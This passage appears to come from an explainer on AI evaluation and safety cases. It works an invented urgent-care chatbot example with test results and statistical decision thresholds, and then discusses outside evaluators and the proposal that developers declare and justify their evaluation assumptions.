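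thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects and the choice of assessors but thinks the access falls well short of Altman's pledge. He points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Evidence about those practices is what DeepMind's reviewers wanted alongside test results. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to hold a second assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release models. For now, OpenAI decides whether its models move to the next stage.

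### A worked case for the urgent-care chatbot

Suppose the city from the earlier example must decide whether to release the cautious version of its chatbot. Before testing, it settles on two claims. The first is that the chatbot will tell no more than 3% of people who need urgent care to wait. The second is that, among people who need urgent care, those who use the chatbot will be no more than two percentage points more likely to stay at home than those who use the existing telephone line. All results in the table are invented, and they are shown with 95% intervals.

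| Evidence (invented) | Claim supported | Gap left | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside team tries 1,500 new urgent cases on the complete system. It tells 30 to wait (2.0%, interval 1.4% to 2.8%). | The rate is below 3% on these cases | Doctors wrote the cases, and patients may describe symptoms less clearly | Continue testing |
| Auditors find a planted fault in 18 of 20 control runs. In the real system, they find that it forgets symptoms when the user changes the subject. | The system can give this bad advice, and the search detects the planted kind of fault | How often the real fault occurs | Fix the fault |
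| The repaired system answers copies of messages from the telephone line. It tells 11 of 250 urgent patients to wait (4.4%, about 2% to 8%). | None, because the interval extends well above 3% | The true rate could still be below 3% | Stop, and make the system treat vague symptoms as urgent more often |
| The changed system passes both earlier tests again. On fresh messages, it tells 21 of 1,200 urgent patients to wait (1.8%, 1.1% to 2.7%). | The rate is below 3% on recent messages | What patients will do with the advice | Begin a trial |
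| In a randomised trial, 1,200 volunteers act out urgent cases. Of 600 with the chatbot, 30 stay at home, compared with 36 of 600 with the telephone line (difference −1.0 point, −3.6 to 1.6). | The chatbot is within the two-point margin | The volunteers weren't ill, and the trial didn't measure crowding | Open in one district |

The third row shows why the city shouldn't average its results. The doctors' cases and the patients' messages gave different rates because they measured different things, and the messages are closer to real use. Pooling them would give 41 failures in 1,750 cases, or 2.3%, which looks acceptable only because the easier cases outnumbered the harder ones.

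The change that followed also has a drawback. Suppose it raises the rate of needless alarms among people who don't need urgent care from 20% to 24%. Per 10,000 users, the change would then cause 380 more needless trips and prevent about 13 false reassurances. With the original severity weights of 1 for a needless trip and 100 for a false reassurance, it prevents about 1,300 units of harm and adds 380. If a false reassurance has a weight of only 30, the change prevents about 390 units, almost the same as it adds.

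The district has 10,000 users, of whom about 500 need urgent care. Before the service opens, the city agrees on how it will interpret the number of false reassurances in the hospital records. If there are seven or fewer, the upper end of the interval is below 3%, and the city will expand the service. If there are 24 or more, the city will close it, because a system with a true rate of 3% would produce that many only about 2% of the time. A count from 8 to 23 would neither confirm nor refute the claim.

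A result in that middle range is likely even if the chatbot is good. A chatbot with a true rate of 2% would give seven or fewer false reassurances only about 22% of the time. The city therefore needs to decide in advance what an inconclusive result means.

### Who has to prove what

Finding 15 false reassurances in 500 urgent cases doesn't prove that the chatbot meets the limit or that it exceeds it. The result therefore isn't enough to justify expanding the service if the developer has the burden of proof, or closing it if critics do.

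*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that where the risks are catastrophic, developers who use evaluations to argue for safety should have to list and justify their assumptions, and outside experts should review them. One assumption is that the evaluators have thought of every relevant route to harm. Another is that a model that fails a simplified task would also fail the dangerous one. A third is that the tests brought out the model's full ability.

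Forecasts about future models need further assumptions, such as that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to act on them. Regulation could halt development if the evaluations revealed unacceptable danger or the assumptions were inadequately justified. For high-risk systems, reviewers would have to judge the assumptions very likely to hold. Barnett and Thiergart still think developers should run evaluations whose assumptions they can't justify, because the results can be informative, but they object to using those results to argue that a system is safe.

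As in their argument about what tests can show, they make some allowance for misuse by people but see no clear way to justify the belief that testers have drawn out everything a model could do on its own. Until there is one, their rule, applied strictly, could stop the development of advanced models however well they did in tests.

The main objection is that a standard nobody can meet blocks useful systems along with dangerous ones. If regulators had demanded proof of a low death rate before release, Waymo's cars could not have entered service. Even developers who favour safety cases don't claim to meet the highest standards. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges how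 hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The two sides are partly talking about different systems. The objection is strongest when failures are limited and visible and people can withdraw the system in time, as they can with a chatbot in one district. It is much weaker for a model that could help start an epidemic, because there may be no chance to correct the first mistake. The harm from delay also differs. Keeping the telephone line for another three months might harm a few patients, whereas withholding a treatment for a common fatal disease could lead to many deaths.

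Declaring assumptions also takes much less work than proving them. A developer can write down that it expects oversight of AI to work as well as oversight of staff, even if it can't yet show this, and reviewers can then look for counterexamples. It therefore seems reasonable to require developers to declare their assumptions whenever people rely on an evaluation for safety, and to demand stronger justification when the possible harm is more severe or harder to reverse.

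If the result is inconclusive, the city could reasonably keep the service in one district while it collects more data. With 1,000 urgent cases instead of 500, it could confirm the claim if there were 19 or fewer false reassurances. A chatbot with a true false-reassurance rate of 2% would have about a 47% chance of meeting that threshold. The extra time would expose more patients to a system that might exceed the limit, so the city should set an end date and decide beforehand what it will do if the result is still unclear.
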